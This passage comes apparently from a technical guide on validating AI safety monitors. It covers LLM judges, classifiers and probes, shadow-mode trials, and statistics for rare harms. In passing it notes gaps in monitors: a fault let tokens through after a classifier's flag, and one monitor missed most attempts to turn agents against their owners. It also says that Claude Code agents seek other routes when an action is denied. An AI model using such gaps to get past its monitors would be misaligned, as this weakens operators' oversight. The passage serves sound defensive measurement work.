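
A score can pass all of these comparisons by tracking something that only accompanies the harm. The ChatGPT study counted a conversation as positive if any message in it triggered a classifier, and acknowledged that this makes false positives more likely in long conversations. If each harmless message independently had a 0.1% chance of triggering the classifier, a conversation with 10 messages would have about a 1% chance of being counted, but one with 200 messages would have about an 18% chance. The score would then rise with use even if nobody were dependent. The study included a further analysis to adjust for this.

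Removing every correlation with length would be a mistake, because heavy users may really be more dependent. The score should still separate dependent users from others when their conversations are similar in length, topic or tone. For example, it should distinguish a grieving widow from a user who has stopped seeing friends, even if both write long, sad and affectionate messages.

Differences in scores between products can also mislead. In an early sample of nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most of the classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often on voice conversations as on text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the classifiers that examine the model's own messages fired most often on text. The earlier gap may therefore have come more from who chose voice, and what they used it for, than from voice itself. Phang and colleagues analysed only conversations in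 English, so their results don't show how the classifiers perform in other languages.

To test for these problems directly, an operator could also take 50 conversations that the labellers agreed were harmless and have a clinician add one sign of reliance from the guide to each, such as a remark that the user cancelled dinner with friends to keep chatting. A second copy of each conversation would get an equally long and equally warm remark with no such sign. A good metric would flag only the first copy. If it flagged both, it would be responding to warmth or length.

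Finding 45 of the 50 planted signs would give a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. Recall on live traffic would probably be lower, because a clinician working from a guide writes clearer examples than users do, and the test covers only the kinds of harm that the guide mentions. A poor result would be more informative, because a metric that misses obvious planted signs is unlikely to find subtle real ones. The test should also record whether each copy crosses the threshold, not only which copy scores higher, because Schwarz's probes usually ranked his matched pairs correctly but still had no good threshold.

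### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports such measurements from the company's own product, which companies rarely publish. It covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. OpenAI wrote a detailed guide, or taxonomy, for each area and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. The emotional reliance taxonomy separates healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

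| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users per week showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by experts | 39% (677 answers) | 52% (630) | 42% (507) |
| Desired behaviour in automated tests, August to October version of GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
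| Estimated fall in undesired answers in live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

These percentages are small and depend heavily on the definitions. Within the suicide category, the user figure counts only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Nguyen and colleagues found reliance behaviours in 9.8% of users' messages on companion apps, more than 300 times OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT. People use the two kinds of product differently, which could explain much of this gap, but the study's broader definition must account for some of it.

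OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially, that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on estimates of such rare events, and that future figures may not be comparable with these. It says in a footnote that its system has to accept some false positives to achieve useful recall, but the publication gives neither the system's precision nor its recall. This omission matters because a detector that wrongly flagged 3 in 10,000 ordinary messages would produce the whole 0.03% for emotional reliance even if no user were reliant. Researchers can correct an estimated rate for such errors only if they know how often the detector makes them.

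Clinicians judging whether the model's answers were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. They did not judge whether a user was reliant or psychotic, so this figure doesn't validate the estimates of how common those conditions are. It is also raw agreement, without a kappa to correct for chance. At 74% agreement, kappa would be about 0.48 if both clinicians found half of the answers undesirable, but only 0.19 if both found a fifth undesirable.

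The expert reviews, automated tests and live traffic all indicate that the model improved, which is some evidence of convergence, but the size of the improvement differs between them. For emotional reliance, the experts found 42% fewer undesired answers, while the automated tests imply a fall of about 94%. This gap doesn't prove that the automated graders are too lenient, because the experts compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests used an earlier GPT-5 as the baseline. Checking for leniency would require clinicians and automated graders to score the same answers, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often the two agree.

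According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models grade these tests. OpenAI built the new tests for reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates on those tests are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary traffic. Choosing cases this way also tends to make an older model look worse compared with a newer one.

### Testing LLM judges in the same way

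An LLM judge may be the safety metric itself or supply the labels for checking a metric that takes less compute. The second use needs particular care because a probe trained to imitate a judge will also match its mistakes. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure nobody has properly validated can create a false sense of security.

Running a judge twice on the same material is a common check, but it only detects random errors. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random errors concern reliability and systematic errors concern validity. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, demonstrated the difference with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements, mostly about which of two answers is better. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a repeat reliability above 0.95, but swapping the order of the answers showed that both clearly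 favoured one position. Bias towards longer answers was negligible in all 21 judges, although earlier research had found it to be large.

In the same study, judges that agreed with human labels about 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers, had a kappa of around 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two figures to chance, but chance agreement would have to be about 71% to explain it, which is implausible for labels as balanced as these. Part of the gap probably arises because the agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie. A judge's rank also depended on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on a test with objectively correct answers. A good result on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise emotional reliance.

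A metric that scores one exchange at a time can't be biased by the order of answers, but it can have other biases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured text they had written themselves, and later work linking this to how familiar the text was. This matters to any company that grades its model's answers with a model of its own. But *SecRespond* (2026), a test of AI agents that respond to computer break-ins, found no noticeable favouritism among judges from three companies. A security expert who graded a sample under the same rubric, without seeing the judges' scores, agreed with them almost perfectly (weighted kappa of 0.94).

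LLM judges do less well when the criteria are harder to define. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) had two people assess 64 chatbot answers to messages imitating users with psychosis, using seven yes-or-no criteria that clinicians had helped to write. The two people's labels had a kappa of 0.80. Three LLM judges scored 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against the labels the two people then agreed on. A majority vote of the three judges scored 0.74, no better than the best single judge.

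Agreement with the human labels varied widely between criteria. The best judge matched them perfectly on whether the answer failed to suggest professional help, but the majority vote reached only 0.34 on whether the answer embellished the user's delusion. For an operator who wants to block answers that feed delusions, the 0.34 is more relevant than the overall 0.74. The two people who labeled the answers had no clinical training. All the messages imitated users with psychosis, so the study doesn't measure how often the judges would raise false alarms about other users.

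Many validations are even weaker. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covered 49 studies, which used a median of two human evaluators. Only one study checked whether the judge treated people differently by race, gender or socioeconomic status. The tests in the other 48 could therefore miss a judge that rates text in one dialect as more distressed than text in another.

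### How expert disagreement limits accuracy

If experts disagree about the labels, even a perfect metric will appear to make mistakes. Suppose that every case has a correct answer and that each expert independently gets it right with probability *q*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If they agree 74% of the time, the middle of OpenAI's range, *q* is about 0.85. A metric that was always right would match a single expert's labels only about 85% of the time. If three experts voted on each case, the majority would be right about 94% of the time, so the same metric would appear about 94% accurate.

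Experts may also disagree because there is no single correct answer. Psychiatrists could reasonably differ on whether a chatbot should have challenged a belief or let it pass. A metric can then do no better than predict the majority opinion, and how often that matches a randomly chosen expert depends on how the disagreement is spread across cases. If experts split 85 to 15 on every case, the limit is about 85%. If they are unanimous on 48% of cases and evenly split on the other 52%, the limit is 74%, even though two experts would agree about 74% of the time under either pattern. Adding voters wouldn't help with the evenly split cases, because their majority label depends on chance.

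A claim of 95% accuracy against one expert's labels deserves scrutiny when experts agree with each other only 74% of the time. The test cases may have been unusually easy, or the metric may have been fitted to that expert's habits. LLM judges have a similar problem. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) had a language model rate four kinds of empathy. The model agreed least with people on the two kinds where people agreed least with one another.

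Operators can partly get around this limit by keeping each expert's label, not just the majority vote, and reporting the metric's errors separately for unanimous and disputed cases. If the metric flags a case that every expert found harmless, it is clearly wrong, and that is a strong argument against letting it block outputs. When the experts disagree, a better classifier can't settle the matter, so the operator has to decide which experts' view its policy will follow.

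## How is a metric tried on live traffic without affecting users?

Operators test a metric on live traffic in shadow mode. They run the metric and record what it would have done, but every answer still reaches the user unchanged. This helps them find harmless material that the metric wrongly flags. A metric can make such errors even if it agrees with experts on every labelled example, because a test set only approximates the real mix of requests.

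The idea is older than language models. A website's owner can publish a report-only list of the sources from which its pages may load scripts and images, and browsers will report violations but still load the material. An email domain's owner can ask receiving servers to report messages that fail an authenticity check but not to reject them. Medical researchers run silent trials, in which a model makes predictions about current patients but their clinicians don't see the predictions.

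### A silent trial in a children's hospital

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery for an obstruction. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on images held back from the training data. From August to December 2020, the team ran it on new patients at their Toronto hospital while the clinicians carried on as usual. On these 523 kidneys, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney, including the 387 that were not obstructed.

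The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC on the same kidneys to about 0.85.

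By then the team had used those 523 kidneys to repair the model, so they were no longer a fair test of it. The team added them to the training data and ran a second silent trial on 711 new kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91. (At its threshold the repaired model still flagged 46% of the unobstructed kidneys.)

A silent trial can also show that a condition is more or less common than the test set suggested. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a model that ran silently in a hospital in May and June 2020. Patients deteriorated within 96 hours after 10.1% of the 375 exams, compared with 20.3% in the test set. If half of a model's flags were correct at a deterioration rate of 20.3%, only about 31% would be correct at a rate of 10.1%, assuming the same error rates.

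Hospitals eventually learn which children had surgery and which patients got worse, but a company that runs a chatbot rarely learns what a user did with an answer. Somebody therefore has to read and judge the flagged exchanges, which is most of the work in a shadow trial.

### The procedure

1. Fix the version of the metric, its threshold and the written definition of the harm.
2. Copy the traffic to a separate system, or tap it by running the metric alongside the model.
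3. Score each exchange and record whether the metric would have blocked it.
4. Leave the output alone.
5. Review a sample of the flags, and some exchanges that the metric did not flag.
6. Fix whatever the review exposes, and start the count again with the new version.

Copying traffic for later scoring suits a safety classifier or an LLM judge, which needs only the text and can run hours later on spare machines. A probe also needs the model's activations, which take up a lot of storage. When Cunningham and colleagues developed their probes, they found that saving activations took far longer than recomputing them, so running a probe while the model writes its answer is usually simpler. Either way, the metric should run outside the request path so the user gets an answer even if the metric crashes.

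The operator has to keep the metric's flags from anyone who might act on them, as well as leaving outputs unchanged. If the support team starts suspending flagged accounts in the second week, the third week's traffic will be missing those accounts and will no longer be what the operator set out to measure.

After a fix, the count has to start again on new exchanges. Suppose 40 of the first 50 flags come from chemistry teachers, and the operator rewrites the rule until it passes all 40. The new rule's success on those exchanges provides no information about the next group it will misjudge. The operator can still use them as a regression test, a set of old cases that every later version must get right.

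*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes an LLM judge that Uber uses to keep its customer-facing agents to their jobs, so that a ride-booking assistant doesn't give medical advice, for example. Staff never edit a policy that is in use, even in shadow mode. They edit a copy and test it on examples that weren't used to make the change. They keep related conversations and near-duplicates on the same side of this split, because otherwise a policy could pass the test just because it was fitted to almost the same text.

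### What to log and what to delete

Uber's system records the decision, the agent involved, whether the text was a request or a response, the policy version, the time taken and the final outcome. The table adds other fields that a trial of a blocking metric needs.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The score itself, as well as the decision | The operator can later calculate the flag rate at other thresholds |
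| Versions of the metric and of the model it watches | Results from different versions don't belong in one count |
| The point in the answer where the score first crossed the threshold | With a block, the user would have received only the text before it |
| What the existing safeguard did | Disagreements between the two are good candidates for review |
| Time taken to compute the score | A slow metric would delay every answer once it could block |
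| Exchanges that the metric failed to score | Otherwise they look the same as harmless ones |
| Product, language and type of customer | A low overall flag rate can hide a high one in a small group |
| The chance that the exchange had of being picked for review | Without it, nobody can estimate rates for all traffic from the sample |

Failures to score can be more common than flags. At Uber, 2.1% of prompts exceed the judge's length limit, and the system rejects them without running the judge. A metric can also be too slow to use. Uber wanted at least 90% of calls to the judge to finish within 100 milliseconds, which ruled out every model it could only reach through another company's servers.

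A shadow log is also sensitive because it links accounts with suspected weapons research or suicidal thoughts, and most of those suspicions are wrong when the harm is rare. Pal and colleagues keep raw prompts and responses out of their routine statistics. When staff need the text for debugging or improving a policy, the company keeps only a sample, removes or masks details, restricts who can read it and deletes it after a set period.

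Once the operator deletes text, it can't try a revised rule on it. If a contract forbids keeping a customer's text, the operator can count that customer's flags but can't check whether they were correct. That could leave a serious gap in the review if the customers with the strictest contracts, such as hospitals and banks, also ask the most unusual harmless questions. The operator could fill part of the gap by asking a few of these customers to review their own flags.

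### Which exchanges to review, and how long to run

An operator that can afford it should score all traffic, since a sample can easily contain no harmful exchanges. If 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, a random 1% sample of the million will include none of the 10 about 90% of the time. Scoring everything is realistic with a probe but may cost too much with an LLM judge. Uber runs its new policies on a sample.

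At a flag rate of 0.05%, a service with 10 million exchanges a day would produce 5,000 flags a day, far more than a small team can read. The team can instead estimate precision from a random sample of the flags. Limiting how many come from any one account helps, because a single customer's automated script might otherwise supply half the sample, but the final estimate then has to correct for this limit.

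Reviewers should not know which exchanges the metric flagged, so they also need to review some unflagged ones. Uber first gives unlabelled exchanges to a stronger LLM judge that doesn't receive the guardrail's decision. Reviewers then settle the cases where the judge and guardrail disagree. They also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, because reviewing only disagreements would miss every mistake that both make. Pal and colleagues also warn that block rates and disagreements with the current policy are not error rates, because the current policy may be wrong.

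How long a trial should run depends partly on traffic volume. A metric that flags 0.05% of exchanges would produce about 15 flags in 30,000 exchanges, which a small company might need two weeks to collect and a large one less than a minute. Even a large company needs a longer trial, though, because traffic changes over the week and the year. A trial that runs from Monday to Friday includes no weekend users, and one in July includes few students revising for exams. A full month is a sensible minimum for a general chatbot, and a major change to the product during that month is a reason to extend the trial.

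### A month of Claude traffic

The most detailed published figures from shadow mode on a large chatbot come from Anthropic's weapons classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. In a million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the larger classifier and the system would flag 500, so more than 99% of the exchanges the probe sent were not flagged.

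The trial therefore measured cost as well as refusals. The share of traffic that the probe sends on determines how often the expensive classifier runs, and the team could only measure that share on real traffic. The team compared the result with three of its earlier designs.

| System | Threshold setting on WildChat | Flag rate on production traffic | Computing cost, relative to the oldest design |
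|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 0.1% flagged | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% flagged | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Larger one alone: 0.1% flagged | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | Not stated | 0.050% | 3.5% |

For the three systems with a stated setting, WildChat, the public collection of conversations, suggested a flag rate between 1.4 and 2.8 times as high as the one on Anthropic's own traffic. The two systems set to exactly the same 0.1% ended up at 0.073% and 0.038%, so an operator could not have corrected for the difference by multiplying every result by the same number. (The larger classifier in the third system had the 0.1% setting when used alone, so the pair together would flag no more than that on WildChat.)

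The paper also compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because one figure is a share of queries and the other a share of conversations. In the earlier study, adding the classifiers to a model that already refused some requests increased refusals by 0.38% of the 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 refusals. The 0.05% is a share of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 0.4% of conversations with eight queries would contain at least one flag.

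The table gives a fairer comparison. The team's own version of the older design flagged 0.073%, so the final system's 0.050% is a reduction of about a third, rather than the 87% obtained by comparing 0.38% with 0.05%. Two of the intermediate systems flagged less than the final one. The final system's clear advantages are that it uses 3.5% as much compute as the oldest design and better resists determined testers.

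All four production figures are flag rates. Cunningham and colleagues report no review of the flagged exchanges, so the 0.05% might be almost all false alarms or might include many real attempts to get help with weapons.

It is also unclear which period each rate covers. The text gives the dates of the month-long trial, but according to a figure caption, the rates come from the first week after deployment. If the older systems were already blocking when the team measured them, their rates would include people who tried again after a refusal, and the shadow rate would not. The systems also guarded three different Claude models, whose users may have asked for different things.

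### Two small trials on agents

Small teams have published more about the errors in their shadow trials, though they ran them on much less traffic. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a metric for a set of language-model programs that write daily digests and analyses. It checks for cases where the programs have turned an error into fluent but false text. In one past case, a program received error pages instead of its source material and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis". The metric checks each text against five fixed rules, and an LLM judge examines anything they flag.

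On 29 June 2026, in the metric's first run on real output, a rule against repeated filler text flagged star ratings, which about ten of the sources used properly. Uncorrected, the rule would have flagged them every day. Wu corrected it the same day and began the official count on 30 June. The metric then ran for 26 days without a flag, which puts only a loose upper limit on its false-alarm rate.

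Wu had pre-registered the trial, committing to its rules before looking at the data. The rules fixed how to classify each day, what would count as a false positive and when the metric could leave shadow mode. They also required Wu to publish a result even if nothing happened. The metric then spent 12 recorded days in an alert mode, where a flag would lower quality scores and page a person but not block anything. It raised no flags there either, so precision would be zero divided by zero, and Wu reports it as undefined rather than perfect.

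There are good reasons to doubt that 26 days without an alarm meant all was well. In offline tests, the rules had caught all six known failures but none of four new kinds. On 18 August, after the trial, the person running the system noticed two false credibility labels in a routine digest that the metric had passed. In late September, an audit found that when a source published several times a day, the metric had checked only the last instalment, so the trial had covered less text than Wu believed at the time. The trial also involved only one person's system, and Wu both built and judged the metric, with help from Claude.

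A lack of flags may mean that the metric has failed, so operators can test it by sending a known bad example through the live system every day from a test account. If the log doesn't show a flag for that example, the metric has stopped working or isn't receiving the traffic.

*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) reports a busier trial of Nous, a monitor that checks AI agents' tool calls for actions that would hurt the company using the agents, such as sending its private data to an outsider. Nous ran in shadow mode for just over 11 days beside an older system of fixed rules and scored 30,204 calls. The two systems agreed on 99.47% of them. Nous flagged 161 calls that the rules had allowed, of which the developers count 157 as real catches and 4 as false alarms.

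The high agreement is weak evidence, because two systems that allow nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. The 157 catches would be much better evidence if they were all confirmed, but Zhang and Jiang checked only a sample. The reviewer had developed Nous and knew its decision in each case. This matters a good deal because the 4 false alarms and most of the catches were the same kind of event, in which an agent read data and then sent it to somebody, and the reviewer had to decide whether the recipient was entitled to it.

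Taken at face value, the result also means that about one call in 190 was harmful. An independent reviewer might have found that the definition was too broad, or that the company had a serious problem that its rules had missed. Zhang and Jiang describe no check of the calls that both systems allowed, so the trial can't show how much Nous missed. In a separate test, Nous stopped only 4 of 27 attempts to make an agent act against its owner. The company nevertheless made Nous its main safeguard after the trial, and the developers then saw no problems.

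### What shadow mode cannot show

A trial that blocks nothing can't measure how users react to being blocked. A nurse whose question about overdoses is blocked may rephrase it, give up or move to a competitor's product. If each blocked user tries twice more and is blocked both times, the flag rate will be three times what the trial predicted. If most get an answer on the second try, blocking harms them less than the trial suggested. People with bad intentions also try again, so the metric may catch a smaller share of them than it did in the trial, when they had no reason to change their requests.

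The same problem arises within a single agent task. When the gate in Claude Code denies an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. In shadow mode the action goes ahead, so the rest of the session differs from what would have followed a real block. Therefore, only the first flag in each session reliably shows what the metric would have blocked.

An operator can measure users' reactions only by letting the metric affect some of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide to training and deploying automated controllers, distinguishes shadow mode, which is passive, from an A/B test, which sends a fraction of users through the new system. For safety-critical networks, it recommends starting with shadow mode and moving to an A/B test or small rollout only once the risk has a known limit. Uber follows the same order, enforcing a policy that passes its shadow trial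 on a limited scale before using it everywhere.

Shadow mode also doesn't test the block itself. During outside testing of Anthropic's first weapons classifiers, a fault in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A shadow trial would have recorded those flags as successes. Wu found two faults of this kind around the end of the shadow trial. The setting meant to turn on the alerts didn't reach the program, and on the first day with alerts enabled, flags would not have lowered the quality scores as intended.

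Finally, harm continues while the trial runs. If Zhang and Jiang were right about their 157 catches, then about 14 harmful actions a day went ahead while Nous recorded them. Keeping the existing safeguard switched on limits this harm but doesn't remove it, since the new metric is meant to catch what the old one misses. Someone checking flags from a suicide-risk score could also open a message from a person in danger, perhaps days after that person sent it. The operator needs to decide before the trial how quickly people will read the most serious flags and when a reviewer may step in.

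## How are false alarms and missed cases counted when the harm is rare?

After a shadow trial, the operator has a short list of exchanges that the metric flagged and a very long list that it didn't. Reviewers can usually read enough of the short list to count the false alarms. The misses are in the long list, where a reviewer might read tens of thousands of harmless exchanges without finding one. An operator can therefore know a metric's false-positive rate quite precisely and have almost no idea of its recall.

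### What reviewers learn from flagged and unflagged exchanges

In the earlier example, the metric flagged 500 of one million exchanges, so the operator knew before anyone read them that there were at most 500 false alarms. Only 9 of the flags were correct, which left 491 false alarms and made the false-positive rate very close to the flag rate.

If reviewers read a random sample of 200 flags and find 4 harmful exchanges, the estimated precision is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 5%.

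Calculating recall also requires the number of misses, which reviewers can't find by reading only flagged exchanges. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, examined this problem for an EU law that requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. They tested a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of which human raters had called toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, and 58% of those were toxic. Its accuracy, meaning the share of all comments it handled correctly, was nearly 95%, but its recall was only 33%. Accuracy was high because most comments were harmless and the filter left them up.

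To calculate recall without labelling every comment, a platform has to estimate how many toxic comments remain. In this example, 4.1% of the unfiltered comments were toxic. Estimating that share to within a fifth of its value would take about 2,200 labels from a random sample, and would put recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. If only 10 unflagged exchanges in a million were harmful, the same relative precision would take about 9.6 million labels.

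### When reviewers find no harm at all

With rare harms, a sample of unflagged exchanges will often contain nothing harmful. This still gives an upper limit on the miss rate. If a share *p* of unflagged exchanges is harmful, the probability of finding none in *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

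When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged exchanges and find no harm, up to 3 in 10,000 could still be harmful, or about 300 per million. A metric that caught 9 harmful exchanges in a million could therefore have missed anywhere from none to about 300, so its recall could be anywhere from 100% down to about 3% (9 of 309). To show that the metric catches at least half of the harmful exchanges, reviewers would have to read about 330,000 unflagged ones without finding any harm.

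The same rule applies to false alarms. The metric that Wu ran in shadow mode for 26 days without a flag could still raise a false alarm on about 11% of days, or roughly three a month. For very small samples, the exact equation is better than the shortcut. Wu's offline test included only four clean texts, and the metric flagged none of them. The shortcut gives an upper limit of 75% for the false-positive rate, while the exact equation gives 53%.

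Even when a metric catches nothing, it is possible to estimate an upper limit on its recall. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used generated conversations rather than real customers to study an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, and the automatic pass/fail check caught none of them. By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on the check's recall for such defects is about 13%.

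These limits assume that reviewers recognise harm when they read it. In the same study, two people independently read 80 conversations. One reported defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, the defect was real and one reader had missed it. If reviewers notice only half of the harmful exchanges they read, finding none in a sample of 10,000 gives an upper limit of about 600 misses per million instead of 300.

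### Reading more of the likely cases

Reviewers can find misses faster by using the metric's scores. In stratified sampling, the operator sorts the unflagged exchanges into groups by score, has reviewers read a random sample from each group, and scales the number of misses found in each sample up to the size of its group.

In a hypothetical example, a metric for a more common harm flags 2,000 of one million exchanges, and reviewers find that 400 of these are harmful. They then read 6,000 of the unflagged exchanges.

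| Score | Unflagged exchanges | Read | Harmful found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 8,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 400 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 180 |
| Low | 900,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 580 misses, so the estimated recall is 400 out of 980, or 41%. For each group, the standard error of the estimated misses is *N* × √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*), where *N* is the group's size, *h* the share of harmful exchanges found in it and *n* the number read. The standard errors are 55 for the first group and 90 for the second, which together give a 95% confidence interval of about 373 to 787 misses, or recall between 34% and 52%. A simple random sample of 6,000 would probably have contained only three or four harmful exchanges, giving an interval from near zero to about 1,200 misses.

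However, the narrower interval is misleading. Because reviewers found no harm in the low-scoring group, the formula assigns that group no uncertainty. By the rule of three, up to 1 in 1,000 of those exchanges could be harmful, which would add 900 misses. If we add these to the upper end of the interval, recall could be as low as 19%. Sorting by score makes it much easier to count harm that the metric almost caught, but reviewers can only rule out other misses by reading many low-scoring exchanges.

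In simulations by Wei and colleagues, good stratification reduced labelling by up to half. They recommend using groups of equal size, labelling a small pilot sample from each, and then putting most of the remaining labels in the groups whose pilot results vary most. They sorted the comments with a separate trained classifier. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the results, because humans still supply the labels.

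Importance sampling gives each exchange its own probability of selection, which rises with its score, instead of sorting exchanges into fixed groups. Each harmful exchange found counts as one divided by that probability, so one with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as 10 and one with a 1 in 5,000 chance counts as 5,000. Finding a single harmful exchange with a low score can therefore change the estimate substantially. Every exchange needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out part of the traffic.

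Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined stratification and importance sampling by using importance sampling within each group. They tested this on 342,035 records from a proprietary dataset, where a classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time. With 500 labels, the mean squared error of the estimated error rate was about a sixth of what random sampling gave. Importance sampling alone reduced it to about a quarter, and stratification alone to about two fifths.

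On a small breast cancer dataset, however, the scores predicted the errors poorly, and importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling. The proprietary dataset also contained about 1,500 errors, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for a harm that occurs 10 times in a million exchanges.

### Correcting the errors of an LLM judge

An LLM judge can read far more exchanges than people can, but its own errors then distort the count. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in terms of the judge's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. If the judge marks a share *a* of all exchanges as harmful, then

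estimated prevalence = (*a* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The numerator removes the false alarms that the judge would raise if there were no harm, and the denominator corrects for the cases it misses. Suppose a judge with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate marks 3% of exchanges as harmful. The corrected prevalence is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 2.2%.

Now suppose that only 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful. The same judge marks about 1.009% of all exchanges, and false alarms account for almost exactly 1 percentage point of that. The correction would still work if the operator knew the false-positive rate exactly, though in practice the operator has to estimate it. If the judge wrongly marks 10 of 1,000 harmless exchanges, the estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected prevalence is negative at the high end of that interval and about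 0.5% at the low end, some 50 times the true value.

Measuring the judge more precisely would fix this, but it would take an impractical amount of labelling. To estimate a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 to within half its value, people would have to label about 19 million harmless exchanges just to measure the judge's false-positive rate. They could reach the same precision without the judge by labelling about 154,000 exchanges from live traffic.

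Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction is better than using the same number of human labels for a direct count, assuming unlimited judgements from the LLM. According to their formula, a judge that is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless exchanges is worth using only if the prevalence of harm is between about 1% and 99%. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, the range is 17% to 83%. So for an accurate judge, the method stops being worthwhile roughly when harm becomes rarer than the judge's errors.

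Published attempts have run into the same problem:

- In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the judge's false-positive rate for one film catalogue rested on only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.
- The judge in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which looked for similar pairs in reviews of scientific papers, wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The study therefore sets the corrected prevalence to zero whenever the judge marks less than 3.2% of pairs. A safety team with that rule could report that there was no harm when there was some.
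- Zhang and colleagues point out that if an automatic check flags nothing, the corrected estimate can't be above zero, even though human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects in the same conversations.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in live traffic as on the labelled examples. That assumption is doubtful for safety metrics because their false-positive rates change with the mix of traffic.

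### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, called prediction-powered inference, avoids estimating the judge's two error rates separately. People label a random sample of the traffic that the judge has also labelled. The operator then takes the judge's result for all traffic and subtracts the average difference between the judge and the people on that sample. A variant called PPI++ starts from the human result instead and uses the judge only to adjust it:

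estimate = *human rate in sample* + λ × (*judge's rate in all traffic* − *judge's rate in sample*)

The weight λ depends on how strongly the judge's labels correlate with the human labels. If they are uncorrelated, λ is zero and the operator uses only the human labels.

For example, suppose a judge marks 3.0% of a million exchanges as harmful. People label a random sample of 2,000 from the full million and call 44 harmful. The judge marks 62 of the same 2,000, including 36 of the 44. These invented counts give the following estimates.

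| Method | Estimated prevalence | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.20% | ±0.64 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 2.08% | ±0.69 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.10% | ±0.57 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.58) | 2.14% | ±0.47 points |

PPI++ has the smallest margin, equivalent to nearly doubling the number of human labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction does slightly worse than ignoring the judge.

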